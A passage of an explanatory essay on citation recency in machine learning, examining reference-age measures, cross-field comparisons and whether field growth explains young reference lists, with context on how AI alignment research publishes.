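# Citation recency in machine learning and the rediscovery of older safety ideas

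## How papers credit earlier work, and the claim about machine learning

Citation recency is the tendency of research papers to cite new work more than old work. Papers in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, cite newer work than papers in most other disciplines. Researchers who study the safety of AI systems have also proposed several ideas that closely resemble earlier results from control theory, economics, decision theory, computer security and an older style of AI. One possible explanation for both observations is that researchers do not read enough older work and so rediscover what others had already found. This may be right in some cases and wrong in others, and judging it requires some knowledge of what references are for and how machine learning and AI safety researchers publish.

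### What a reference list does

A research paper normally ends with a list of references to the earlier works it mentions, and each of those works receives a citation. References give credit to whoever had an idea first. They also support the paper's argument, since an author who writes that some training method is unstable can send a doubtful reader to the original experiment instead of repeating it. Newcomers can use the list as a guide to further reading. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, a study of citation habits across 20 fields, add that researchers discuss related work to confirm or reject earlier findings and to compare a new proposal with what came before. Researchers can test a new method against an older, simpler one (a baseline) only if they know the older one exists.

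A missing reference is not always a fault. Sometimes there is no room for it. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), a study of papers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI concerned with text and speech), reports that no major NLP conference allowed an extra page for references until EMNLP did in 2008. Many medical journals limit the number of references, which Wahle and colleagues suspect pushes authors toward recent studies and away from foundational ones. Some ideas also become so familiar that people use them without naming a source, as physicists do with Newton's laws. The sociologist Robert Merton called this obliteration by incorporation; a shorter name is absorption.

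An absorbed idea is still in use, so its author loses credit but readers lose little. In a rediscovery, by contrast, someone has to redo the work because they don't know the result has already been published. Failure to cite relevant earlier work, whatever the cause, is called citation amnesia. The term comes from Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, and dates from around 1980. Wahle and colleagues list deliberate omission, forgetfulness and lack of awareness among its causes, with lack of awareness especially relevant when the older work belongs to a different field. They accept that some forgetting is useful because it makes space for new ideas, but warn that too much leads to needless reinvention.

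### How machine learning publishes

In most sciences, researchers publish mainly in journals. They submit a manuscript whenever it is ready, and review may take a year or more. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the best known. Each conference has a fixed deadline for complete papers, and reviewers read them over the following months. An accepted paper has roughly the standing of a journal article in other fields.

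The field also has journals, on a small scale. NeurIPS (2026) announced that its December meetings in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris would include presentations of 88 journal papers, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which reviews on a rolling schedule. *Rejoinder* (2026), a paper on a peer-review experiment at ICML 2026, reports that the conference received 26,600 valid submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that AAAI, a broader AI conference, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about double the year before. ICLR 2027 looks set to pass 60,000 submissions.

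That last figure comes from *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for reforming conference review, which also describes how organisers are coping. ICLR now caps submissions at 20 per author and restricts authors who have never published at a major venue, citing a shortage of qualified reviewers. Several conferences require each submission to supply one of its authors as a reviewer. Peer review is one of the few points at which a stranger can tell authors that their result has already been published, and reviewers increasingly come from the same fast-growing population as authors. Probably few of them know the control theory of the 1970s, though the submission figures alone cannot show this.

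Most machine learning researchers share their work before the conference by posting a preprint, a complete draft that anyone can read, on the public server arXiv. Other researchers may build on it and cite it before any reviewer has approved it. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, says in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a Transformer article on how the field organises itself, that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference opens. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a non-profit that does AI safety research, complains in the same article that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Because papers circulate this quickly, they can gather citations within months of being written, which by itself makes the works in other papers' reference lists more recent.

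Much of the research from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek comes out as reports that, according to *Rejoinder*, "cannot wait for the peer review process". Some company papers go through an internal review instead. A former OpenAI employee described the one there to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments were mostly about how a paper would look and seldom about its rigour. Staff reviewing a paper this way have no obvious reason to check whether earlier work had proved the same result. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had already found a growing role for industrial laboratories and a declining reliance on psychology and cognitive science.

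### How alignment research grew up on web forums

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It is part of a wider field, the study of catastrophic risks from AI. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) divides the history of that wider field into three periods. Until about 2000 the work was mostly speculation, such as the statistician I. J. Good's argument that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom began to treat advanced AI as a rational agent and to reason about it with decision theory. After Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and with the success of large neural networks, the field gained funding and researchers,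 and experiments became common.

Alignment researchers borrowed from decision theory early and openly, so it would be wrong to say they ignored older fields entirely. They may still have missed particular results.

According to Burden et al., much of the discussion settled during the 2000s in online communities and a few research centres, where the vocabulary became more standard. The main community site is LessWrong, a forum devoted to rationality. In October 2018 its developers opened a companion site for technical work, which Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, presented as a new hub for the field and a replacement for a smaller forum that MIRI had run for two years. Every post on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, but a member has to promote a LessWrong post or comment for it to appear on the Alignment Forum. Readers' votes give each post and each author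 a score, and an outsider whose contributions members often promote becomes a candidate for membership. Transformer notes that newcomers have to win the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment for a living.

Forum comments have real strengths as a filter for quality. They are detailed and come quickly, from people who care about the subject. But the people who comment have largely read the same things as the author, and a post needs no reference list. The forums are also not the only place where the AI safety community produces and spreads knowledge. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the community's habits, lists them alongside forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Some posts are eventually cited in the formal literature. The notes to the chapter by Burden et al., for example, cite Alignment Forum posts by Paul Christiano,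 Richard Ngo and others alongside journal articles.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023, in remarks that Transformer reprints, that safety researchers outside universities tended to give him one of a few reasons for staying outside the usual venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. These answers describe people who seldom meet a reviewer from another discipline, though none is a judgment on the older literature. Some NLP researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, "reinvent" methods that NLP already had.

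The separation is less sharp than it was. Many alignment papers now go through the ordinary conferences, and in *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), managing editors Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced plans for a peer-reviewed journal. They intend to pay reviewers and publish a reviewer's guide with each accepted paper. They write that forums and preprint servers avoid the slowness of journals but generally don't certify quality.

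### The older fields

Most of the earlier results at issue come from a handful of disciplines with journals and vocabularies of their own.

Cybernetics, named after a 1948 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, studied control and communication in animals and machines, with feedback as its central idea. Control theory, a related branch of engineering and mathematics, studies how to keep a system such as an aircraft or a chemical plant near a desired state by measuring its behaviour and correcting it.

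Decision theory is about what one agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Game theory extends this to several agents whose results depend on one another's choices. Economists have used game theory since the 1940s to study bargaining, threats and promises.

Econometrics is the statistics of economic data. Econometricians spend much of their effort separating causes from correlations and working out whether a relationship measured under one policy will hold under another.

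Symbolic AI dominated AI research from the 1950s into the 1980s. Its programs stored knowledge as explicit statements and rules, and solved problems by search and logical inference. A neural network instead stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers.

Computer security is the study of protecting systems from deliberate attack. Its practitioners commonly assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and will adapt to it.

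### The claim in five premises

The claim under examination is that machine learning's preference for recent work has led safety researchers to miss older results that would have helped them. It needs five premises:

1. Machine learning papers cite younger work than papers in other fields do.
2. The growth of the field does not fully explain this.
3. Relevant older results on safety problems existed.
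4. Later authors missed those results, and had not simply absorbed them.
5. Knowing the results would have changed the later work.

Premise 1 can be checked by counting. The usual measure is citation age, the publication year of the citing paper minus that of the cited work. Wahle and colleagues found a mean citation age of 9.6 years in machine learning and 11.5 in mathematics, but the means for medicine and engineering were about the same as for machine learning. The section on how old the references are covers these measurements. The premise would fail if the gap came from the choice of database or the kinds of paper in it.

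Growth (premise 2) matters because a field that doubles in size every few years has a mostly recent literature, so even references picked at random would be mostly recent. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, argue that the falling age of references in AI is an artefact of how fast these fields produce new knowledge. If they are right, young reference lists are to be expected in a fast-growing field and would not be evidence of neglect. Wahle and colleagues disagree, because they found that the decline persists after adjusting for the number of papers. The section on growth discusses this dispute.

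Counting references cannot settle premises 3 and 4. Wahle and colleagues concede that deciding how much good old work a field has forgotten is subjective and takes expert judgment. An average citation age also doesn't show which works are missing from a reference list, and the averages come from databases of papers, which include few of the forum posts where much alignment research first appeared. Both premises therefore have to be judged case by case. They could be false in the field with the most recent references, or true in one that cites plenty of old work, since one overlooked paper barely changes an average.

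Premise 3 fails when the old and new work are only loosely alike, for instance when two papers share a metaphor but prove different things. Premise 4 fails if the later authors cited the earlier work, or if the idea had reached them through textbooks and common usage. The section on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong, explains how to distinguish these possibilities. The next five sections apply both premises to control theory and econometrics, proxy goals in statistics and economics, symbolic AI, decision theory and game theory, and interpretability. A later section examines why older work is missed in the cases where premise 4 holds.

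Premise 5 is the hardest to establish, because it concerns work that nobody did. Each case study examines what the earlier publication contained that the later authors lacked, and the section on what is lost when older results go unread compares the findings. Premise 5 can be false even when the other four are true, because the later authors may have rebuilt the whole result in an afternoon, or the old theorem may rest on assumptions that a neural network does not satisfy.

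## How old the references in machine learning papers are

Whether machine learning papers cite newer work than papers in other fields (premise 1) depends partly on how citation age is measured. Researchers use several measures, and a change that halves one can leave another unchanged. The studies also use different databases, and none of the large studies covers years after 2023.

### Measures of citation age

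A reference's age is the number of years between its publication and the publication of the paper that cites it. A paper's mean and median citation ages are the mean and median of its references' ages.

Other measures count the references that are older or newer than a set age. The old share is the percentage of references older than ten years, although some studies also include those that are exactly ten. Price's index, named after the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, is the percentage of references from the five years before the paper's publication, so a higher value means more of the references are recent.

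The citation half-life of a reference list is the number of years one has to go back to cover half the references, which is their median age. Some researchers also use the term for how quickly citations to a work decline after their peak.

Suppose a machine learning paper from 2022 has ten references, published in 2022, 2021, 2021, 2020, 2020, 2019, 2018, 2016, 2011 and 1972. Their ages are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 11 and 50 years, so the mean age is 8 years and the median is 2.5. Two of the references are more than ten years old, and seven are from the last five years.

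If the author replaces the 1972 control theory textbook with a paper from 2010, the ages add up to 42 and the mean drops to 4.2, but the other measures stay the same. If the author instead keeps the textbook and adds ten papers from 2021, every measure makes the list look younger, even though the author has removed nothing.

| Measure | Original list | Textbook replaced by a 2010 paper | Ten papers from 2021 added |
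|---|---|---|---|
| Mean citation age | 8.0 years | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |
| Median citation age (half-life) | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Share older than ten years | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Price's index | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| Number of works older than ten years | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom row matters most for whether a field has stopped reading its older literature, and few studies report it.

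### Reference ages in NLP

NLP has the most detailed measurements, because a free online archive, the ACL Anthology, holds the papers from its main conferences and journals. In *On Forgetting to Cite Older Papers*, Bollmann and Elliott (2020) used software to extract 264,957 references from the PDFs of 8,722 papers that appeared there between 2010 and 2019. The mean age of the references rose from 7.27 years in 2010 to 7.69 in 2013, then fell to 5.53 in 2019. The median fell from 6 years to 3 between 2013 and 2019. The ages from early and late in the decade still overlap considerably. A random reference from a 2012 paper has a 59% chance of having been older when cited than a random reference from a 2019 paper.

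Bollmann and Elliott reported a pattern like the one in the bottom row of the table. The average paper cited about the same number of works at least 15 years old throughout the decade. Reference lists became younger mainly because references were added, as in the last column of the example, and most of the extra references were to work no more than three years old. Limits on reference pages do not seem to explain the pattern. The ACL conference imposed them in 2011 and from 2013 to 2015, but the number of references per paper still rose during the second period.

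This is only partly reassuring, because the steady number of old references went to a shrinking set of works. The most cited old paper in 2019, with 250 citations, was the 2002 paper that introduced BLEU, a standard way of scoring machine translations. A 1997 paper on the LSTM, a type of neural network, was third, and a 1992 paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, was fourth. In Bollmann and Elliott's collection, nobody cited the LSTM paper before 2014 or the reinforcement learning paper before 2016. NLP researchers had started citing old neural network papers that had become useful. Part of the steady count comes from this revival of one kind of old work, and it could hide a decline in citations of other kinds.

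Bollmann and Elliott also discarded any reference more than 50 years old, because most of these were software errors. Fewer than 1% of the dates fell outside their limits, so discarding them barely changes the averages. But the cutoff would have excluded a 2019 paper's citation of Wiener's 1948 book on cybernetics.

*Forgotten Knowledge* covers a longer period and more of the archive. It uses 71,568 papers up to the end of 2021, with reference lists from Semantic Scholar, a free database of scientific papers. It averages the ages of the references within each paper and then averages across papers, whereas Bollmann and Elliott pooled all the references from a year, which gives more weight to papers with long lists. The overall mean age was 6.01 years. About 62% of references were to work from the preceding five years (in effect, Price's index), and about 17% were more than ten years old. Papers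 most often cited work from the year before, and the frequency halved with roughly every four additional years of age.

In NLP papers, the share of references at least ten years old rose from 1990 to a peak of about 30% in 2014, with one dip around 2000. By 2021 it had fallen to about 17.5%, erasing the whole gain since 1990. (The overall figure of 17% is lower than even the 2021 figure, probably in part because it excludes references that are exactly ten years old.) Older references had also become more common across computer science. *Forgotten Knowledge* cites an earlier study by Verstak and colleagues, who found that 28% of the references in computer science papers from 2013 were more than ten years old, and that this share had grown by 39% since 1990. They thought the internet had made old papers easier to find. *Forgotten Knowledge* attributes the fall in NLP after 2014 to the arrival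 of deep learning (large neural networks with many layers) and the surge in papers that came with it.

The age of references also varies by topic within NLP. Papers with "word alignment" or "Penn Treebank" in the title, both long-established subjects, had some of the oldest references, while those with "language models" or "question answering" had some of the youngest. Among NLP papers from the 1990s, there was almost no relation between how many citations a paper received and how widely its references were spread over the years. Among papers from the 2000s and early 2010s, the relation was strong and negative, so the most cited papers tended to have references from a narrower range of years. *Forgotten Knowledge* describes this as a danger because newcomers are likely to take highly cited papers as their models. The relation may also arise because the first papers in a new area have little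 history to cite and collect many citations from the papers that follow them.

### Comparisons across fields

None of this shows that machine learning differs from other disciplines, because that would take a study that treats several disciplines in the same way. Nguyen and Eger collected about 300,000 papers posted on arXiv between 2013 and 2022, in 15 subject categories, and looked up their references in Semantic Scholar. They counted each paper only in its primary category. The table gives the mean and median citation age, in years, for eight of the categories.

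| arXiv category | Mean, 2013 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2013 | Median, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (cs.LG) | 10.91 | 7.61 | 7 | 4 |
| NLP (cs.CL) | 10.90 | 6.15 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Computer vision (cs.CV) | 9.54 | 5.93 | 7 | 4 |
| Cryptography and security (cs.CR) | 9.71 | 7.59 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Information theory (cs.IT) | 9.70 | 10.01 | 5 | 5 |
| Particle physics (hep-ph) | 10.34 | 13.66 | 5.5 | 8 |
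| Statistical methodology (stat.ME) | 13.26 | 14.68 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Partial differential equations (math.AP) | 14.93 | 17.17 | 10 | 12 |

In 2013, machine learning papers had slightly older references than papers in particle physics or information theory. By 2022, their references were 6.1 years younger than those in particle physics and 2.4 years younger than those in information theory. The median age of machine learning references fell along with the mean, so a few very old references can't have caused the change. Most of the fall happened by 2020, when the mean was 7.68 years, and it hardly changed in the next two years. Semantic Scholar's software marks some references as highly influential, mainly because the citing paper mentions them repeatedly. Nguyen and Eger found that these were about 0.8 years younger than the average reference.

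Nguyen and Eger retrieved reference lists for only 29,688 of 57,935 machine learning papers, compared with nearly all of the papers on differential equations, because many of their requests to Semantic Scholar timed out. The missing lists should not bias the results if the failures were random. The economics figures for 2020 to 2022 are identical to those for statistical finance to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. This matters here because economics is one of the older fields that safety researchers may have overlooked. The shares of old references are also hard to reconcile with the median ages. In 2022 the median reference age in the differential equations category was 12 years, yet Nguyen and Eger report that only 20% of references were at least ten years old.

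Wahle and colleagues compared more fields over a longer period. They used OpenAlex, an open database of about 240 million papers, and sampled about 1% of each field's papers from 1980 to 2023. The machine learning sample had 36,634 papers and the medical one 588,175. NLP had the lowest mean citation age, at 9.44 years, followed by medicine (9.47), engineering (9.53) and machine learning (9.63). The mean was 10.14 years for computer science as a whole, 10.75 for physics, 11.52 for mathematics and 14.90 for history. The margins of error for the four lowest fields are between 0.12 and 0.14 years, which is too wide to rank them reliably.

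These figures differ widely from those on arXiv. Machine learning and mathematics are 1.9 years apart in OpenAlex, while machine learning and differential equations were 9.6 years apart on arXiv in 2022. One reason is that Wahle and colleagues pooled papers from more than four decades. A mathematician writing in 1985 had fewer decades of journals to cite than one writing in 2022, which lowers the pooled mean for mathematics. Machine learning papers from the early 2010s cited older work than recent ones do, which raises the pooled mean for machine learning. Differential equations is also only one branch of mathematics, and its papers may cite unusually old work.

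How papers are assigned to fields probably matters as much. OpenAlex can give a paper several field labels, and it counts about 3.7 million papers as machine learning. Nguyen and Eger found about 58,000 papers with machine learning as their primary category in ten years of arXiv. Many of the 3.7 million presumably apply a learning method to problems in hospitals or factories, and some will also count as medicine or engineering, which brings the averages of these fields closer together. The arXiv figures are a better guide to the habits of people who research machine learning itself, despite the missing lists.

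The type of publication may also explain some of the difference between mathematics and machine learning, because mathematicians publish mainly in journals and machine learning researchers do not. *Forgotten Knowledge* found a mean citation age of 7.16 years for journal articles and 5.91 for conference papers in the same discipline. Bollmann and Elliott found that in 2017, articles in the journal *Computational Linguistics* cited on average as many as 17 works that were at least 15 years old, while conference papers cited between two and four. Journal articles are longer and take longer to appear.

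Premise 1 holds when machine learning is compared with mathematics and physics, though the size of the difference depends on the data. It does not hold against medicine in OpenAlex, and arXiv has too little medical research to check it there. The comparison with medicine matters because few people would conclude from medical papers' references that researchers have forgotten their field's past. Reviews, for example, can pass on old findings. If a 2022 paper cites a 2021 review of trials from the 1980s, the reference counts as one year old. Surveys and textbooks could do the same for machine learning, so its researchers could know older work well even if their papers cite mostly recent work.

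The average age of a paper's references also mixes references to its own field with references to others. Wahle and colleagues separated the two for NLP. The computer science works that NLP papers cited were mostly 4 to 10 years old. Works from other disciplines were typically 10 to 20 years old, and a fair number were as much as 40 years old. References to mathematics and linguistics averaged about 13 years, but those to engineering averaged only 4.1. Machine learning papers also cite newer work from their own field than from others. Since researchers who cite work outside computer science often cite something old, a low average partly reflects how rarely researchers cite other fields.

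### What the 12.8% fall measures

Wahle and colleagues also found falls of 12.8% for NLP and 5.5% for machine learning from earlier peaks. But they use the 12.8% figure for two different quantities. In the abstract, and where they adjust for the number of papers, they describe it as a fall in mean citation age. In the results on change over time, they describe it as a fall in the share of references more than ten years old, and the accompanying graph plots that share.

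The 12.8% fall is almost certainly in the share of old references, not in the mean citation age. The graph supports this reading, and so does the growth-adjusted mean. Wahle and colleagues adjust for growth by dividing the mean citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers, and for NLP the result falls by 10.4%. Because the number of NLP papers was growing, the adjustment makes the fall larger, so the unadjusted mean must have fallen by less than 10.4%. The 12.8% is a relative fall, so a share of 40% would have dropped to about 35%.

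That is mild compared with the ACL Anthology, where the drop from about 30% to 17.5% is a relative fall of about 42%. The difference may again come from how papers are labelled, because OpenAlex counts about 965,000 papers as NLP and the Anthology has fewer than a tenth as many. If so, the fall was steepest at the main NLP conferences, and OpenAlex's broader definition of NLP dilutes it. OpenAlex also shows declines of 4.6% for linguistics and 2.8% for mathematics. The decline in mathematics contrasts with the rise on arXiv, but the OpenAlex figure covers the whole discipline and uses a different measure.

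### Papers from 2025

None of these series extends past 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Writing soon afterwards, Nguyen and Eger expected large language models to have made reference lists younger again in 2023, though they also thought the age of references would soon stop falling.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the newest figures in *Citing Less Critically*, which compares the citations that language models suggest with those that people choose. They used a language model to label the purpose of each citation in 1,746 papers from the 2025 meetings of ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading NLP conferences. Works that the human authors contrasted with their own, such as rival methods, conflicting findings and baselines, averaged 2.25 years old. Works cited in support averaged 2.93 years, and those mentioned as background averaged 3.07. Weighting these by how common each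 purpose was gives an overall average of roughly 2.9 years.

This figure is not directly comparable with the 5.53 years that Bollmann and Elliott found for 2019, which is almost twice as high, because the two studies count different things. Liu and colleagues count a work each time the text cites it, so a work cited five times counts five times, while in a reference list it counts once. Nguyen and Eger's result on influential references suggests that works cited repeatedly are younger than average. Liu and colleagues also dropped the 13% of citations that they could not match to a record in their database, Dimensions. Old books and technical reports may well be over-represented among those, since they often lack the standard identifiers that make matching easy. Liu and colleagues also averaged within each paper separately for each citation purpose, and used only papers whose source files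 were on arXiv.

Some of the fall is probably still real. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that the references in 2025 papers on reward models are 3.6 years old on average, which is also well below the older NLP figures. And the differences between citation purposes in Liu and colleagues' results do not depend on comparisons with earlier studies. When NLP authors cite work that theirs improves on or disagrees with, that work is usually about two years old.

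There seems to be no equivalent figure for NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR papers from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025), examined about 50,000 papers from ten AI conferences and found that industry-funded ones cite newer work. The sample includes ICML and ICLR but not NeurIPS, which the study's database did not cover, and it ends in 2022.

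According to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), the average reference list at NeurIPS grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to about 61 in 2022. Three old works would make up 27% of the shorter list and 5% of the longer one. The share of old works cited at NeurIPS could therefore fall steeply even if papers cited as many of them as ever.

*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) compared the age of references in submitted papers with reviewers' scores. Papers with older references received lower scores for empirical novelty, which is the newness of their experimental results. Scores for technical novelty, which is the newness of the ideas and methods, hardly varied with the age of the references. Reviewers may be marking papers down for relying on old work. Another possible explanation is that papers on new subjects would tend to score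 well for novelty and have few old works to cite.

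## Whether growth of the field explains the young references

Premise 2 is that the field's growth does not fully explain why references in machine learning are young. Testing it requires estimating how old the references would be if growth were the only influence on their age.

### A null model of random citing

A null model can estimate how young references would be if the field's growth were the only cause. It assumes that authors choose their references at random from everything published so far, so a paper from 1975 is as likely to be chosen as one from last month. Ghaffari and Wilson (2023) call this the uniform model in *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles*.

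Suppose the total number of papers, P(t), grows at a steady rate g, so that it is proportional to e^(gt). The papers that are at least *a* years old today are the ones that already existed *a* years ago. Their share of the literature, and so of a randomly chosen reference list, is

P(t − a) / P(t) = e^(−ga)

In this model, citation age follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/g and a median of about 0.69/g, where g is the field's growth rate. The distribution does not depend on the field's size, so a field with a thousand papers and a field with a million have the same expected citation age if they grow at the same rate.

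If researchers chose references at random from a literature growing 4% a year, which is about the rate for science as a whole, the mean age of the references would be 25 years and the median 17. Real references are much younger. Even history, the field with the oldest references in the OpenAlex comparison, had a mean of 14.9 years. Researchers in every field therefore seem to prefer newer work.

Nguyen and Eger counted 696 machine learning papers on arXiv in 2013 and 13,754 in 2022, roughly a twentyfold rise. That is a continuous growth rate g of about 0.33, or 39% a year, which gives an expected mean reference age of 3 years. The observed mean in 2022 was 7.61 years, so by this calculation machine learning authors cite older work than the field's growth would predict.

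But the field cannot have grown this fast throughout its history. Suppose instead that g was 0.05 until 2013 and 0.33 afterwards. About 26% of the papers available in 2022 would then date from before 2013, with an average age of 29 years, and the rest would average 2.5 years. The expected mean age would be about 9.4 years, so a mean of 7.61 years looks young by comparison.

| Assumed growth rate (illustrations only) | Expected mean age, 2013 | Expected mean age, 2022 |
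|---|---|---|
| 0.33 throughout | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 0.05 until 2013, then 0.33 | 20.0 years | 9.4 years |
| *Observed on arXiv* | *10.9 years* | *7.6 years* |

Changing one assumption about the years before 2013 is enough to reverse the conclusion. The average age of a field's references therefore cannot show, by itself, whether its researchers neglect old work or have a lot of new work to choose from.

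The change over time is more informative. In the second illustration, random citing would reduce the mean reference age by 53% between 2013 and 2022, whereas the observed fall was 30%. Even under the assumption that makes the 2022 figure look young, growth of the field would more than explain the decline.

### The dispute between Nguyen and Eger and Wahle and colleagues

Nguyen and Eger argue that falling citation ages are to be expected in a fast-moving field. They compared the yearly change in citation age with the yearly growth in submissions across their 15 arXiv categories. The four AI categories grew fast and their citation ages fell, while the more established computer science categories grew slowly and their citation ages stayed fairly stable. In particle physics and differential equations, where output had largely stagnated, references became older. The null model also predicts this,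 because references age when growth slows. However, 15 categories is a small sample, and the four AI categories have much in common besides their growth.

Submissions to the main ACL conferences, the leading ones in NLP, rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022. At the 2013 rate, it would have taken about five years to receive as many submissions as arrived in 2022.

NLP papers on arXiv increased about 33-fold over the same period, while ACL submissions increased fivefold. Part of the difference is probably because more researchers began to post preprints, which makes a field seem to grow faster than it does. Growth rates for machine learning taken from arXiv may have the same problem.

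The share of the fall that growth explains depends heavily on which of the two counts is used. Suppose NLP grew by about 9% a year before 2013, the rate at which random citing would give the mean age of 10.9 years observed that year. If the field then grew as fast as its arXiv count, the expected mean age in 2022 is 4.4 years. If it grew as fast as ACL submissions, the expected mean is 8.7 years. The observed mean was 6.15 years, so growth would explain the whole fall on the first count and a little under half of it on the second. Both expected ages would be lower, and growth would explain more, if NLP authors already preferred newer papers in 2013 and kept the same preference.

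Wahle and colleagues reject the growth explanation. They divided the average citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers, and this volume-adjusted average citation age still fell by 10.4% in NLP. They conclude that many fields cite recent work out of proportion to the growth in papers.

The adjustment does not remove the effect of growth. If a field doubles from 100,000 to 200,000 papers, the logarithm rises by only about 6%, so the doubling barely affects the measure. A more serious problem is that the expected age in the null model depends on the rate of growth, not on volume. In a field that grows at a steady 5% a year, random citing gives a mean age of 20 years every year, but the volume-adjusted age keeps falling because the number of papers keeps rising. The measure would therefore show a growing bias even though citing had not changed.

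The adjustment also works in the wrong direction, because it makes the fall in citation age larger. If faster growth lowers citation ages, correcting for it should make the fall smaller. The 10.4% figure therefore cannot show that something other than growth was responsible, or even, on its own, that the mean age in NLP fell.

Wahle and colleagues also report low correlations between a field's volume and its mean citation age, 0.19 for NLP and 0.29 for machine learning over the whole period from 1980. But in machine learning the correlation was 0.75 between 2000 and 2010 and −0.50 between 2010 and 2020. Since the number of papers rises in most years, the correlation mostly reflects whether references were getting older or younger, and the two decades partly cancel out. A correlation between citation age and the field's growth rate would be a better test.

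Their more persuasive argument is that many fields have grown, but the age of the work cited has changed differently from field to field. They suggest that reviewers who favour recent references, pressure to publish and the spread of preprints may all play a part. They do not claim to have found the cause, and say it is unclear how anyone could settle the question empirically.

Overall, Nguyen and Eger make the stronger case, but they have shown only that growth could explain the fall. They did not calculate how large a fall growth would produce, and they recommend that future work model the expected age statistically. Premise 2 is therefore unproven, and it may well be false for machine learning as a whole.

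### Growth and citation ages in the rest of science

Studies of science as a whole confirm that a larger literature does not always mean younger references. Verstak, Acharya and colleagues (2014), in *On the Shoulders of Giants*, found that 36% of citations made in 2013 went to work at least ten years old. That share had grown by 28% since 1990, even though the number of papers published each year had almost tripled. It grew in 231 of the 261 subject categories they examined. Martín-Martín, Orduña-Malea and colleagues (2015), in *Reviving the past*, found much the same using a different data source.

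Verstak and colleagues expected growth to lower the share of citations going to old work and easier searching to raise it. Because that share rose twice as much in the second half of the period, when old journals were going online, they concluded that searching had the larger effect. Their evidence about timing is useful, but growth may not have lowered the share at all. In the null model, steady growth leaves the share of old references unchanged, and only accelerating growth reduces it. A tripling over 23 years is about 5% growth a year. At that rate, if papers chose their references at random, 62% would be to work at least ten years old, well above the actual 36%.

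So most of the preference for new work across science must come from something other than the growing number of papers. In *The Time Dimension of Science*, Yin and Wang (2017) separated this preference from growth by dividing the citations to each past year by the number of papers published that year. If authors cited at random, this ratio would be the same for every year, but it still declined with age after an early peak. The ages in an ordinary reference list reflect both this decline and the growth of the literature, and growth has the larger effect for very old work.

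Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *The Memory of Science*, examined 837 million references in papers from 1965 to 2012. The share going to work less than about six years old fell, as did the share going to very old work (more than about 50 years old in the natural sciences). The share going to work of ages in between rose. The average age of references could rise or stay level during such a change, so it would not show that the share going to the oldest work was falling.

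To reproduce this pattern, Pan and colleagues built a simulation in which new papers crowd out old ones. Simple dilution was not enough, so they also assumed that, of two papers with the same number of citations, the one a year older was about 15% less likely to attract the next citation. They also let authors find papers through the reference lists of other papers, so that older work could be found and cited again. They warn that crowding out could lead researchers to repeat work that has already been done.

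*Attention decay in science* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2015) tracked the citations that highly cited papers in medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics received after publication, instead of the ages of the references they listed. Citations to a paper usually peaked two to seven years after publication and then declined, and the decline became faster over the decades. But the rate of decline was roughly constant when time was measured by the number of papers published in the discipline instead of in years.

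Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues attribute the faster decline in citations to researchers' limited capacity to keep up with the literature. If they are right, growth does not rule out neglect, because the growth of a field causes its researchers to miss older work. Their result is less firm in medicine and biology, which showed a slight upward trend. The constant rate also disappeared when they defined the end of a paper's popular period as the first year in which its citations fell below half their peak, rather than the last year in which they were above it.

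Some evidence suggests that growth explains differences between fields as well as changes within them. Citations to physics, mathematics and economics papers from 1984 appear to age at different speeds, but *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) reports that the three curves almost coincide once growth is removed. In *Citation models and research evaluation*, Traag (2022) describes a similar result by Šubelj and Fiala for computer science, in which citation patterns from different years match after adjusting for the number of publications. If machine learning behaves the same way, most of its difference from mathematics comes from growth. However, neither result covers the years when machine learning grew fastest. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) uses a simulation to argue that very rapid growth can instead favour older papers and lead to stagnation.

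### Obsolescence

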